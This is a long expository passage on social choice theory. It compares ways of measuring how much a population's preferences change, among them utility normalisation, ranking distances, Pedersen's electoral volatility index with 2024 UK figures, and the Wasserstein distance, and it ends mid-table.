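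In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) normalise the weights people give to an option's features, rather than the utilities of the options themselves. They assume that a person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of its features, which for a park might be green space, noise and distance from the centre. They then rescale each person's weights to add up to 1, which they describe as giving all voters equal influence. They point out that without some such limit, a single voter with an enormous utility for one option can outweigh everyone else.

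Listing the same park twice doesn't change how much anyone cares about green space, so this normalisation is unaffected. A common alternative makes the utilities of all options add up to 1, and listing b twice then cuts Ana's number for a from 0.53 to 0.36. However, the feature-based normalisation requires someone to choose the features, and Ge and colleagues' version allows only positive ones, so it can't account for something people dread, such as an incinerator.

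### Giving everyone the same variance

Sen was not convinced that the 0-to-1 rule is fairer than its rivals. He noted that one could just as well set the worst option to 0 and make the utilities add up to 1. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) looked for a reason to prefer one method over the others. They wrote mainly about weighing conflicting moral theories, but they expect their arguments to apply to people too. They judge a method by whether it gives everyone "equal say".

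They measure a person's say by how far their preferences are from complete indifference. Someone who is indifferent has no effect on a total, and the further someone is from indifference, the more effect they have. Equal say then means equal distance from indifference. What this implies depends on the distance, and the three options are the ones we used to measure one person's change:

| Distance between utility vectors | What equal say makes the same for everyone |
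|---|---|
| Sum of differences | average gap between an option and the person's median option |
| Euclidean | variance, the average squared gap from the mean |
| Largest difference | range from worst to best |

An analyst can check whether the measure of each person's change and the normalisation of their utilities use the same idea of size. Euclidean distance is inconsistent with normalising utilities from 0 to 1, because the distance measures size by length and the normalisation measures it by range. The angle between centred utilities is consistent with normalising them to equal variance, because that is the same as rescaling them to the same length.

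Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance, partly because of a second argument. Equal say could mean that a very slight increase in the weight of one person's vote improves the expected result for that person by the same amount, on the normalised scale, whoever they are. Only equal variance guarantees this. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, and not how much the change matters to the person, the argument instead supports equalising the average gap between two options.

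They also give examples where the 0-to-1 rule seems wrong. In a similar case, one resident finds five options equally acceptable and five equally unacceptable, while another finds eight options equally good, one wonderful and one terrible. After 0-to-1 normalisation, the average gap between two options is 0.56 for the first resident and 0.2 for the second, so the first has far more influence over most decisions. Equalising variance corrects this by stretching the second resident's scale by a factor of 2.2 relative to the first.

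But equal variance doesn't solve the incinerator problem if all options count equally. With d on the list, the angle for Y falls from 50 degrees to about 0.4. Equal variance works better if the analyst weights options by how likely they are to come up, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose. Suppose the incinerator gets a weight of 1 in 10,000 and a, b and c share the rest equally. The standard deviation of Ana's utilities, which is the square root of the variance, rises from 4.5 to 10.9, so Y shrinks by a factor of 2.4. Under the 0-to-1 rule, Y still shrinks by a factor of 100, because the range depends on the extremes, however unlikely they are. The drawback of weighting is that someone has to choose another set of probabilities.

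The reason for normalising also affects what an analyst can conclude. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate three possible claims: that people's feelings really do have the same spread, that they don't but fairness requires us to act as if they did, and that there is no fact of the matter but we need a common scale anyway. They leave open which is right. Only the first would let an analyst say that Ana's wishes changed more than Ben's. Under the other two, the analyst can say that Ana's wishes changed more on a scale that gives them equal weight.

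### Money, time and noticeable steps

Instead of rescaling, we could express everyone's preferences in something they all value, usually money. If a resident would pay £100 to have the park rather than the library, and would later pay £300, the preference has grown by £200. The unit means the same thing in every survey, and adding an incinerator to the list of options doesn't change it.

An extra pound is worth less to a richer person. A common assumption is that its value is inversely proportional to income. Suppose two residents, one with an income of £200,000 a year and the other £20,000, come to care more about the park, and the change is equally strong for both. Under this assumption, if the poorer resident would now pay £100 more, the richer one would pay £1,000 more and account for 91% of the total increase.

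Measuring preferences in money can also make them appear to change when they haven't. If the poorer resident's income doubles, the amount they would pay for the park doubles too, even though they feel the same about parks and libraries. In a growing economy, preferences would therefore seem to keep changing, which would inflate the denominator and make institutions look less responsive.

We can correct for this by dividing each person's amounts by their income. But that requires judging how much a pound is worth to different people, which is the comparison we were using money to avoid. The Mises Wire commentary, which presents the Austrian school's view, says we can't claim that a dollar gives a poor man more utility than it gives Jeff Bezos. If so, we can't claim that it gives them the same utility either, so an unweighted total of pounds doesn't measure how strongly people feel.

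We could instead ask how many hours a resident would volunteer to get the park. Measuring in hours gives less weight to the rich than measuring in pounds, but more to people without work or children. Everyone has 24 hours a day, but a pensioner with 60 free hours a week can offer more than a parent with two jobs and five free hours. People with money can also buy free time by paying someone else to clean the house.

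Karni and Weymark interpret their measure as a willingness to pay, in which a person gives up some of their chance of getting their best option. Unlike with money, everyone has the same maximum to offer, because nobody's chance can go above 100%. But this measure is equivalent to the 0-to-1 scale, so the dreaded incinerator distorts it in the same way.

In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using a different unit, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. Argenziano and Gilboa revive this idea in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2019), arguing that the standard economic model discards information about the limits of people's perception. Suppose the town can open its library for anything from 0 to 50 hours a week. If Ana notices a difference of one hour and Ben only a difference of five, her range contains 50 noticeable steps and his contains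 10, so her preferences about the library count five times as much. Experiments can measure these steps. But the method gives more weight to a regular visitor, who will notice smaller differences than someone who has never been inside, even if the visitor doesn't need the library more.

### Rankings make the comparison too

Counting reversed pairs avoids the problem of scale, but it still compares changes across people. One person's reversal about two bus-shelter designs counts as much as another's about whether to build a prison next to their house.

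One defence of counting every reversal equally is that it roughly estimates the strength of preferences. Karni and Weymark compare their own assumption to the idea that every step down any person's ranking is the same loss of utility. This is a sensible guess when we know only the rankings. If Ana ranks a, b, c, and we set her utility for a to 1 and for c to 0, then her utility for b could be anywhere in between, and 0.5 is the natural estimate. With many people, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the errors may average out.

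Differences in how strongly people feel don't average out if the people whose rankings changed feel unusually strongly or weakly. Suppose that in the first decade, 100 residents who live beside a main road reverse their ranking of two options, and their utilities move by 0.8 each. In the second decade, 150 residents who live elsewhere reverse their ranking of two options, and their utilities move by 0.1 each. The number of reversals rises from 100 to 150, but the total movement in utility falls from 80 to 15.

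Ge and colleagues give another reason for caution, which is that rankings can leave out a lot of information about utility. They study distortion, which is how far a decision based only on rankings can fall short of the best total utility in the worst case. Without any assumption about utilities, this shortfall has no limit under any voting rule that doesn't use chance. Even when each person's utilities add up to 1, the limit for the best such rule grows with the square of the number of options. Typical shortfalls are presumably much smaller than these worst cases.

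Another problem with the rough-estimate defence is that someone who wants to estimate strength from rankings should use the Spearman distance, which adds up how many places each option moved, instead of counting reversed pairs. With three evenly spaced options, going from a, b, c to b, a, c changes the utilities of a, b and c from (1, 0.5, 0) to (0.5, 1, 0), a total movement of 1. Going from a, b, c to c, b, a changes them to (0, 0.5, 1), a total movement of 2. The complete reversal is therefore twice as large as the single swap, as it is on the Spearman distance, whereas counting reversed pairs makes it three times as large.

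Hausman would reject the estimate itself. He argues that a ranking has no units of distance, and that if we try to create them by counting the options above and below, the result depends on how we divide the options up. Splitting one park into two, for example, changes the count.

The other defence of equal counting is that people have equal standing as citizens. A reversal by one person therefore counts the same as a reversal by another, just as each vote counts once even though some voters care more than others. This is a principle about how to treat people, not a claim about how strongly they feel, so evidence that the roadside residents felt more strongly doesn't refute it.

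This defence is stronger, but it supports fewer conclusions. An analyst who relies on it can say that the town moved its budget by so many points per reversal, counting every citizen's reversals equally. The analyst can't say that people's wishes changed more in the second decade than in the first, if that means people wanted the change more strongly. And if the town responds ten times as strongly to roadside residents as to everyone else, the analyst will see the difference but can't tell whether it is favouritism or a proper response to people with more at stake.

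Equal standing requires that each person have the same maximum possible change, which the swap distance provides for rankings without ties. When ties are allowed, someone who starts out indifferent among all the options can reach only half that maximum, so people without settled opinions have less standing than those with them. The principle also doesn't justify counting someone who reverses three pairs three times as much as someone who reverses one.

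### Sum, Euclidean distance or largest change

After choosing a common scale, the analyst still has to combine the individual changes into one number. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, describe a family of ways to do this that they call votewise distances. We first measure the distance between each person's old and new preferences, giving d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ for n people, and then calculate

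(d₁ᵏ + d₂ᵏ + … + dₙᵏ)^(1/k)

The analyst chooses the number k. If k = 1, the result is the sum of the changes, and if k = 2, it is the Euclidean distance. As k increases, larger changes count for more, and in the limit only the largest individual change counts. If the distance used for each person is a metric, so is the combined distance.

| | One person moves by 10 | Ten people move by 1 each |
|---|---|---|
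| Sum | 10 | 10 |
| Euclidean | 10 | 3.2 |
| Largest change | 10 | 1 |

The sum is the same for a concentrated change and a widespread one. The Euclidean distance is about 3 times as large for the concentrated change, and the largest individual change is 10 times as large. An analyst might prefer one of these two measures if they worry that a society overlooks people whose wishes have changed drastically, for example because of illness or the closure of a factory.

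Elkind and colleagues use these distances to explain voting rules. They propose that the winner of an election should be the option that would need the smallest change in preferences to become everyone's favourite. Suppose four people rank three options a, b, c and a fifth ranks them b, c, a. For a to become everyone's favourite, the fifth person has to reverse two pairs. For b, the other four have to reverse one pair each.

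If we add up the changes, a wins because it needs 2 reversals and b needs 4. This is the Borda rule, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking. If we count only the largest change that anyone has to make, b wins because it needs 1 reversal and a needs 2. This is the threshold rule, which chooses the option whose lowest place in anyone's ranking is highest. The threshold rule therefore gives one person with a strong objection a lot of power, while the Borda rule lets four mild preferences outweigh that objection.

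These connections don't single out one method. Elkind and colleagues show that if we allow any distance and any idea of consensus, essentially every voting rule fits the scheme, so they restrict it to distances built up from individual voters. But an analyst can ask that the measure be consistent with how the society makes decisions. If it decides by adding up its citizens' preferences, measuring a change in those preferences by the largest change in any one person's is an odd choice.

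The choice of how to combine changes also determines how much an error in the common scale distorts the result. Suppose ten people each move by 1, but one of them reported on a scale ten times too long, so the analyst records that person's move as 10. The sum rises from 10 to 19 (1.9 times too large), the Euclidean distance from 3.2 to 10.4 (3.3 times), and the largest change from 1 to 10 (10 times). Since nobody knows the right scale for each person, this is a good reason to prefer the sum. The same reasoning applies to careless answers.

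Comparisons between periods with different population sizes need another adjustment. If a town doubles in size and the newcomers change their preferences exactly as the existing residents do, the sum of the changes doubles, the Euclidean distance rises by a factor of about 1.4 and the largest change stays the same. Dividing the sum by the number of people, or the Euclidean distance by the square root of that number, removes the effect of population size.

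The largest change needs no such correction, but it is very hard to measure with a survey. If a random 1,000 of a town's 100,000 residents answer, the survey has a 99% chance of missing the person whose preferences changed most. The average change among the 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the town's average, and multiplying it by 100,000 estimates the sum.

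## Counting how many people changed their minds

An analyst who doesn't want to judge whether Ana's change was larger than Ben's can count the people who changed their minds. This count is the sum of everyone's discrete distances, and dividing it by the population gives a share between 0 and 1.

Counting the people who changed their minds doesn't require converting Ana's points into Ben's, and the result doesn't depend on whether the survey lists one park or two. In the earlier example, listing a second park raised the first decade's total from 100 reversed pairs to 200, but the number of people who changed their minds is 100 with either list.

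Counting how many people changed their minds treats someone who swaps their ninth and tenth choices the same as someone who reverses their whole ranking. Careless answers can therefore greatly inflate the count. Suppose nobody's preferences change, but in the later survey each person has a 5% chance of swapping any two neighbouring options by mistake. With two options, 5% of people seem to have changed. Ten options have nine neighbouring pairs, so the share rises to 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. If people rate options from 0 to 100, almost everyone will give at least one slightly different number. Faliszewski and colleagues similarly object that the discrete distance is small only when two elections are nearly identical, which they don't expect to see often, so they want a finer measure.

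One remedy is to ignore small changes, for example by counting only people who reversed at least two pairs. But then someone who ranks the options a, b, c in one survey, b, a, c in the next and b, c, a in a third is not counted for either change, although they reversed two pairs in total. Two changes of size 0 add up to a change of size 1, which breaks the triangle inequality. Counting the people who have a new favourite is safer because this count satisfies the triangle inequality. It also equals the choice-based distance when every option is always available. Election researchers use this method when they count voters who switched party.

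### The cheapest matching of old preferences to new

Suppose three people exchange rankings in a circle:

| | Before | After | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | a, b, c | b, c, a | 2 |
| Second person | b, c, a | c, a, b | 2 |
| Third person | c, a, b | a, b, c | 2 |

All three people have changed their minds, and the swap distance is 6 out of a possible 9. But each of the three rankings is still held by exactly one person, so the distribution of preferences is the same. Both before and after, two people prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a.

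To measure the change in the distribution, we pair each old ranking with a new one, ignoring who holds it, and choose the pairing with the smallest total distance. The distances here are:

| Old ranking | To b, c, a | To c, a, b | To a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 0 | 2 |

There are six ways to pair three old rankings with three new ones. Their totals are 0, 4, 4, 4, 6 and 6, so the distance between the distributions is the smallest total, 0. With thousands of people, nobody could list every pairing, but Faliszewski and colleagues point out that a classic matching algorithm efficiently finds the pairing with the smallest total, as long as the options keep their names.

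If the same people make up the population at both dates, one of the possible matchings is the true one. The matching with the smallest total change therefore gives the least that people can have changed in total, and the matching with the largest gives the most. An analyst with two anonymous surveys of these three people would know only that they reversed between 0 and 6 pairs, when they actually reversed 6.

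Even if a population stays evenly split between two options, two surveys that each draw a new random sample of 1,000 people will measure shares that differ by 1.8 percentage points on average. If 5% of people give a wrong answer at random in each survey, nearly 10% will seem to have changed their minds, but errors in opposite directions will mostly cancel out in the distribution.

### Why renaming the options hides what changed

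The isomorphic distance of Faliszewski and colleagues, which also renames the options, is the smallest total over every way of pairing the voters and every way of pairing the options:

distance = min over renamings σ, min over pairings ν, of Σ d(σ(vᵢ), v′ of ν(i))

Here vᵢ is a ranking in one election, v′ of ν(i) is the ranking matched to it in the other, and d is a distance between rankings, such as the swap distance.

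*Map of Elections* (Szufa, 2024) explains the purpose with a toy example. Three children rank a pig, a snail and a rabbit, and three adults rank pizza, salad and risotto. If we rename the pig pizza, the snail salad and the rabbit risotto, the two elections contain exactly the same rankings. This helps researchers who test voting rules on artificial elections check whether those elections resemble real ones. A computer-generated candidate has no counterpart in a French presidential election, so researchers can compare only the pattern of agreement and disagreement.

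Comparing one town at two dates is different, because the options stay the same. A measure that allows them to be renamed counts a reversal that everyone makes as no change. Suppose all the residents move the library above the park. The measured change in their preferences is 0, so the town's sensitivity is 1 divided by 0 if it then builds a library instead of a park, and 0 divided by 0 if it goes on building parks.

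Renaming the options does not remove changes in the pattern of disagreement. If a unanimous town splits into one half that ranks a, b, c and another that ranks c, b, a, the distance is 1.5 reversed pairs per person under any renaming. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) treats the unanimous profile as perfect agreement and the split one as perfect polarisation. An isomorphic distance can therefore help to show whether a society has become more divided, but not whether it now prefers different options.

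The swap distance between two elections is also much harder to calculate with renaming. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as elections grow. Researchers who needed exact values tried every possibility, on elections with at most 10 candidates and 100 voters. To compare voters at different points in time, Faliszewski and colleagues point to the older approach, which keeps the names and adds up the distances voter by voter.

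### Pedersen's index and the voters who switched

Political scientists have long measured changes in the distribution of votes with an index that CISE, the Italian centre for electoral studies, traces to Pedersen (1979):

index = ½ × the sum over parties of |new vote share − old vote share|

The index halves the sum of the absolute changes in vote share because a vote that moves from one party to another would otherwise be counted twice. If one party's share falls from 40% to 30%, another's rises from 20% to 30%, and the others stay the same, the index is 10 points.

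The index comes from matching voters in the first election to voters in the second so that as few as possible change party, where every change counts equally. To find this matching, we keep as many voters as possible with the same party. A party whose share falls from 40% to 30% can keep at most 30% of the electorate, and in general each party can keep the smaller of its two shares. Everyone else has to move, and their share of the electorate is half the sum of the absolute changes in party shares. If the same people vote both times, the index is therefore the smallest share of voters who could have switched.

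The largest parties' vote shares changed as follows at the 2024 UK general election. *The Brexit realignment amid electoral volatility* (Griffiths, Perrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the Conservative figures, and *The Most Disproportionate UK Election* (Miori and Green) gives the others.

| | 2019 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 43.6 | 23.7 | −19.9 |
| Labour | 32.1 | 33.7 | +1.6 |
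| Liberal Democrats | 11.5 | 12.2 | +0.7 |
| Reform UK (Brexit Party in 2019) | 2.0 | 14.3 | +12.3 |

Half the sum of these changes is about 17.3 points. The Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for a different voting system, puts the full index at 20.8 in *A System Out of Step* (2024). On this measure, that makes 2024 the most volatile election since 1931 and more than twice as volatile as 2019.

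The result depends on what counts as the same party. If we treated Reform UK as a new party instead of the Brexit Party's successor, the Brexit Party would lose 2 points, Reform UK would gain 14.3, and the index would be 2 points higher. CISE describes deciding when a party is new as the most important question in its own calculations, which follow fixed rules for mergers and splits.

Researchers have to ask the same people after each election to count how many switched parties. The British Election Study has done this since the 1960s, and it now uses an internet panel. Griffiths and colleagues found that over 40% of respondents voted for a different party in 2024 than in 2019, the highest share on record. They also separated switches within a bloc of similar parties from switches between blocs. The right-conservative bloc contains the Conservatives and Reform UK, and the left-liberal bloc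 contains Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and the nationalist parties.

| | 2017 to 2019 | 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedersen's index | under 10.4 | 20.8 |
| Switched party | roughly a quarter | over 40% |
| Switched within a bloc | around 10% | over 25% |
| Switched between blocs | 11–13% | 11–13% |

The 2019 index follows from the Electoral Reform Society's comparison, and the 2019 total for switchers is an estimate made by adding up the parts. In both elections, at least twice as many people switched as the minimum implied by the index.

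According to Miori and Green, Labour gained voters mainly from the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats but lost about as many to the Liberal Democrats and the Greens, so its share rose by only 1.6 points. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), a German foundation, likewise estimates that there were large movements between parties at Germany's 2025 election that do not show up in the net balances.

Net changes can also mislead about who moved. After the 2024 election, Labour fell by around 14 points in British polls and Reform UK rose by a similar amount, but the main movement of voters wasn't from Labour to Reform, as the newsletter Comment is Freed explains using the panel's May 2025 wave.

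Griffiths and colleagues warn that the panel overstates turnout, so they want to check its 2024 record against a face-to-face survey. Turnout also affects the index, because a party whose supporters stay at home loses vote share without anyone switching. The number of votes cast fell from 32 million to 28.8 million. Counting non-voters as a party in the index would deal with this.

A more serious problem for our purposes is that people can switch votes without changing their preferences. The Electoral Reform Society reports that about one in three voters in 2024 said they had voted tactically. Someone who ranks the Liberal Democrats first, Labour second and the Conservatives last might vote Liberal Democrat in one election and Labour in the next, only because Labour now has the better chance of beating the local Conservative. This adds one to the count of switchers, even though the swap distance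 between the voter's old and new rankings is 0.

People can also change party without changing their minds about policy. Among the voters who supported leaving the European Union in 2019 but chose a left-liberal party in 2024, Griffiths and colleagues found that 21% had turned against Brexit and 19% had become undecided. The remaining voters, around 60%, had changed bloc while apparently keeping their view of Brexit.

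The number of switchers also depends on how the options are split. The share of people who switched rose from roughly a quarter to over 40% with a list of parties, but stayed between 11% and 13% with a list of two blocs. Merging the parties also shrinks the index. The Conservatives and Reform UK together went from 45.6% to 38%, so if we put all other votes in one group, the index falls from 20.8 to 7.6. A British government that changed course by the same amount after both elections would look less responsive in 2024 on the list of parties, and about equally responsive on the list of blocs. Moving the library above two parks instead of one left the number of people who changed their minds the same because the parks moved together, which the Conservatives and Reform UK didn't.

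Analysts sometimes have data on seats but not votes. At the 2023 Dutch election, 36% of seats changed party, the most since 1945, according to Stichting KiezersOnderzoek's *Van Onderstroom naar Doorbraak* (2024). Seat changes are a fair guide to vote changes in the Netherlands, because parties win seats nearly in proportion to their votes. They would be misleading in the United Kingdom, where Labour's share of seats rose by about 32 points in 2024 while its share of votes rose by 1.6. Seats are also an outcome of the election, so putting them in the denominator would mean measuring the outcome twice.

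### Answers on a scale

Pedersen's index counts any change of party as 1, which is reasonable if the options have no natural order. But many surveys use a scale, for example from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Suppose 100 residents give their views on a charge for driving into the town centre, and their opinions might then change in one of two ways. In the first, a conversion, the 20 strong opponents become strong supporters. In the second, a drift, 20 opponents become neutral and 20 supporters become strong supporters.

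| | Strongly oppose | Oppose | Neutral | Support | Strongly support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After the conversion | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| After the drift | 20 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Half the sum of the absolute changes is 20 for the conversion and 40 for the drift. This measure ignores the order of the answers, so moving from one end of the scale to the other counts the same as moving one step.

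The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the smallest total number of steps people would have to move to turn the old distribution of answers into the new one. The conversion takes 20 people four steps each, or 80 steps, and the drift takes 40 people one step each, or 40 steps. This reverses the order of the two changes. A quick way to calculate the distance is to count the people below each boundary between neighbouring answers, before and after the change, and add up the absolute differences. In the conversion, the numbers below the four boundaries fall from 20, 40, 60 and 80 to 0, 20, 40 and 60. Each falls by 20, so the total is 80.

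On fine scales, ignoring the order of the ratings can give absurd results. If 1,000 people all rate the charge at 50 out of 100 and later all rate it at 51, the order-blind distance has its maximum value, the same as if they had all gone from 0 to 100. The Wasserstein distance for the change from 50 to 51 is 1 point per person.

But the Wasserstein distance doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. If everyone except the strong supporters had moved up one step, the answers would also have ended up at 0, 20, 20, 20 and 40. Whether 80 people move one step each or 20 people move four steps each, the total is 80 steps. An analyst with two anonymous surveys couldn't say whether a fifth or four fifths of the town had moved. Some versions of the distance square the number of steps each person moves, which gives a total of 80 for the many small moves and 320 for the few large ones. Those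 versions choose the small moves because they have the lower total, but that follows from the squaring and isn't evidence that people moved that way.

The distance also assumes that all steps are equally long. Going from "oppose" to "neutral" may be a smaller change than going from "neutral" to "support", especially if the town holds a referendum. An analyst can give the steps different lengths but has to justify them.

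Parties fall between the two kinds of list because they have no single order, but some are closer together than others. Griffiths and colleagues use panel members' judgements of where each party stands on redistribution and immigration. An analyst could weight each switch by the distance between the two parties' positions, so that moving from the Conservatives to Reform UK would count for less than moving from the Conservatives to Labour. The positions would need to stay fixed across both elections, since otherwise a loyal voter would seem to have moved whenever voters' view of the party's position changed.

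### What a public wants and what each member wants

The three people who exchanged rankings in a circle all changed their minds, but the group's collective preferences are the same as before. Whether to divide the number of people who changed their minds by anything depends on whose influence we are measuring.

If we want to measure the influence of the public as a whole, changes that cancel out should not count. Suppose 100 residents come to prefer the library to the park, and another 100 do the reverse. The council has no reason to act differently. If the denominator includes all 200 people, the council's sensitivity is 0, the same as that of a council that ignores everyone. But a rule that treats all citizens alike could not have responded to this exchange, so it would be odd to count the lack of response against it.

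The case for measuring the public as a whole is stronger over long periods. Suppose a town's older residents prefer roads, its younger ones prefer trams, and nobody ever changes their mind. After forty years, most of the older residents have died and the town as a whole prefers trams. The number of people who changed their minds is 0, but a council that still built only roads would be ignoring what the town had come to want. Person-by-person measures require each person's preferences at both dates, which don't exist for newcomers or the dead. The distribution of preferences in the town can still be compared between the two dates.

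The counterargument is that a public can have influence while most of its members have none. When the dictator in the earlier example swaps preferences with someone else, the outcome changes but the distribution of preferences doesn't. The analyst can at least tell from the division by 0 that something other than the distribution is driving decisions, but can't tell that the dictator is responsible, which is what someone worried about the concentration of power wants to know.

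Part of the disagreement comes from how the options are described in the survey. Suppose Ana wants her child to go to the north school and Ben wants his to go to the south school, and later each wants the other school for their own child. If parents are surveyed about which school they want for their own child, each school gets one vote both times, so the distribution seems unchanged. But the decision is about who goes where. If the options are "Ana's child north, Ben's south" and "Ana's child south, Ben's north", both parents prefer the first option at the start and the second later. Measured over these options, the distribution changes as much as possible. Defenders of the public's point of view can therefore accept that the school board should respond, provided the options cover the whole decision.

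Counting how many people changed their minds doesn't help with institutions that give some people's votes more effect than others'. Miori and Green found that in 2024 Labour lost votes in seats it already held by large majorities and gained them in seats it held by small ones, so it wasted fewer votes. This, together with tactical voting, a divided right and gains in Scotland, let Labour double its seats. Suppose 1,000 voters in a safe seat switch from Labour to the Greens, and 1,000 in a marginal seat switch from the Greens to Labour. The national shares stay the same, but the marginal seat may have a different winner.

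A compromise is to allow matching only within groups. If we match voters only with others in their own constituency, we count 2,000 changes in the example instead of 0. Treating the whole country as one group gives the distribution distance, and treating each person as a group gives the person-by-person distance. The two sides of the dispute favor these extremes, and the analyst can choose a grouping between them.

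Analysts can also use groups to look for unequal influence without following the same people over time. Suppose richer and poorer residents swap opinions about a property tax, so that the overall distribution stays the same. Two separate surveys that record income would detect the swap, because the distribution within each income group has changed. If the tax then moves towards what the richer residents now want, the analyst has some evidence that they have more influence. The method can detect only inequalities between the groups the analyst chooses, and a survey of 1,000 people would have no group that isolates a single dictator.

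## How often the measures disagree

The choice of measure matters only if it changes an analyst's conclusions. For some pairs of measures, there is a proven limit on how far the conclusions can differ, but for others there is no such limit, and how often they conflict depends on the society.

### Swap distance and Spearman distance

The Spearman distance, which adds up how many places each option moved, is also known as Spearman's footrule. Diaconis and Graham (1977), in *Spearman's Footrule as a Measure of Disarray*, proved that it always lies between one and two times the swap distance, the number of reversed pairs:

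swap distance ≤ Spearman distance ≤ 2 × swap distance

Swapping two neighbouring options moves each by one place, so it adds at most 2 to the Spearman distance. A ranking with three reversed pairs is three such swaps away, so its Spearman distance is at most 6.

For the lower limit, suppose x used to rank above y and now ranks below it. If x fell at least as far as y's old place, we assign the reversed pair to x. Otherwise y must have risen past x's new place, so we assign the pair to y. An option that fell d places reached the old places of d other options, so it is assigned at most d pairs. By the same reasoning, an option that rose d places is assigned fewer than d. The number of reversed pairs therefore can't exceed the total number of places moved.

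Diaconis and Graham also proved a sharper lower limit, for which Hadjicostas and Monico, in *A re-examination of the Diaconis-Graham inequality on the symmetric group*, give a more intuitive proof. The Spearman distance is at least the swap distance plus the Cayley distance, which is the smallest number of exchanges between any two options. It is exactly twice the swap distance if no three options have completely reversed their order. The table shows some changes from a, b, c, d:

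| New ranking | Reversed pairs | Exchanges | Places moved | Places per reversed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c, d | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| c, a, d, b | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| c, d, a, b | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| d, b, c, a | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.2 |
| d, c, b, a | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1.33 |

The two distances disagree about whether c, d, a, b or d, b, c, a is farther from a, b, c, d. Suppose 100 residents move from a, b, c, d to c, d, a, b in one decade, 100 others move from a, b, c, d to d, b, c, a in the next, and the town's budget shifts by 2 percentage points each time. The town's sensitivity then falls by a fifth when measured per reversed pair, from 2/400 to 2/500, but rises by a third when measured per place moved, from 2/800 to 2/600.

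Mathematicians call two distances equivalent if one is always between c and C times the other, for some positive constants c and C. Switching between equivalent distances changes the ratio of two sensitivities by a factor of at most C/c, which is 2 here. If a town's sensitivity per reversed pair has fallen by more than half, its sensitivity per place moved must have fallen too. If it has fallen by a fifth, as in the example, the fall may come from the choice of measure.

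Dasdan (2018), in *A Weighted Generalization of the Graham-Diaconis Inequality for Ranked List Similarity*, proved a version of the inequality for options with different weights. Kumar and Vassilvitskii found that a variant also holds for their weighted distances. An analyst can therefore give two similar parks less weight and keep the link between the two distances.

Typical disagreements are smaller than the worst case. In *An Experimental (yet fully rigorous!) Study of a certain "Measure Of Disarray"*, Ekhad and Zeilberger (2021) calculated the correlation between the two distances when people rerank their options at random. The correlation, which is 1 for measures that rise in exact proportion, is about 0.93 for ten options and approaches 3/√10, or about 0.95, as the number of options grows.

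If two measures have a joint normal distribution with correlation r, they put two random changes in opposite orders with probability arccos(r)/π. Ekhad and Zeilberger found strong evidence that the two distances approach such a distribution. With a correlation of 0.95, they would then disagree about which of two random changes is larger roughly 10% of the time.

People rarely rerank everything at random, and the ratio of the Spearman distance to the number of reversed pairs depends on how much each person changed. Swapping two neighbouring options reverses one pair and moves the options two places in total. Reranking ten options at random reverses an average of 22.5 pairs and moves the options an average of 33 places in total, or about 1.5 places per pair. Suppose 450 residents each swap two neighbouring options in one decade, and 20 residents rerank ten options at random in the next. Both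 decades have about 450 reversed pairs, but the Spearman total is 900 in the first and about 660 in the second. The Spearman distance therefore gives relatively more weight to many small changes than the count of reversed pairs does.

### Weaker limits for other ranking distances

The choice-based distance is also equivalent to the swap distance if all feasible sets are equally likely, but the limit is much weaker. Each reversed pair changes the choice from the set that contains only those two options, so the number of sets where the choice changes is at least the number of reversed pairs. If a person's choice from any set changes, the old and new picks must be a reversed pair, so the number of sets where the choice changes is at most the number of reversed pairs times the number of sets that contain a given pair, which is 8 for five options and 256 for ten.

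Swapping the bottom two options reaches the lower limit, and swapping the top two reaches the upper one. With ten options, the two measures could therefore give ratios between two decades' sensitivities that differ by a factor of 256. Counting the people who changed has a similar problem, because a person who changed their ranking of ten options may have reversed anywhere from 1 to 45 pairs. With limits this loose, an analyst can't tell whether a town's responsiveness has halved or doubled.

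### Ranking distances and utility distances

No fixed multiple limits the gap between the swap distance and a distance between utilities. Two changes are enough to prove it:

| | Before | After | Reversed pairs | Utility points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A near-tie flips | (10, 9.99, 0) | (9.99, 10, 0) | 1 | 0.02 |
| A large gap shrinks | (10, 9, 0) | (10, 1, 0) | 0 | 8 |

We can make the utility movement per reversed pair as small as we like by starting from an even closer tie. The second change, Y, reverses no pairs, so its swap distance is zero and no multiple of it reaches 8. The measures still disagree after we remove the scale, because the angle between the centred utilities is about 0.1 degrees for the near-tie and 50 degrees for Y.

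If people rate options in whole numbers without ties, the number of reversed pairs sets a minimum for the total movement in ratings. Every gap is at least 1 point in both surveys, so the two options in a reversed pair must move by a combined 2 points or more. With m options, each option belongs to at most m − 1 reversed pairs, so the total movement is at least 2/(m − 1) points per reversed pair. For three options, that is 1 point per reversed pair.

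Utilities can still change a lot without reversing any pairs. Suppose someone rates ten options from 0 to 100. Their favourite stays at 100 and their least favourite at 0, while the other eight fall from 99, 98, …, 92 to 8, 7, …, 1. The utilities move by 728 points in total, but no pair of options changes order.

How often the two kinds of measure disagree depends on how many people are close to indifference. Suppose we measure how much more each resident likes a park than a library on a common scale, so that a negative number means the resident prefers the library. In each of three towns, everyone moves 0.2 points towards the library:

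| Town | Strength of preference for the park, before | Residents who reverse the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Polarised | half between 0.5 and 1, half between −1 and −0.5 | 0% |
| Evenly spread | −1 to 1 | 10% |
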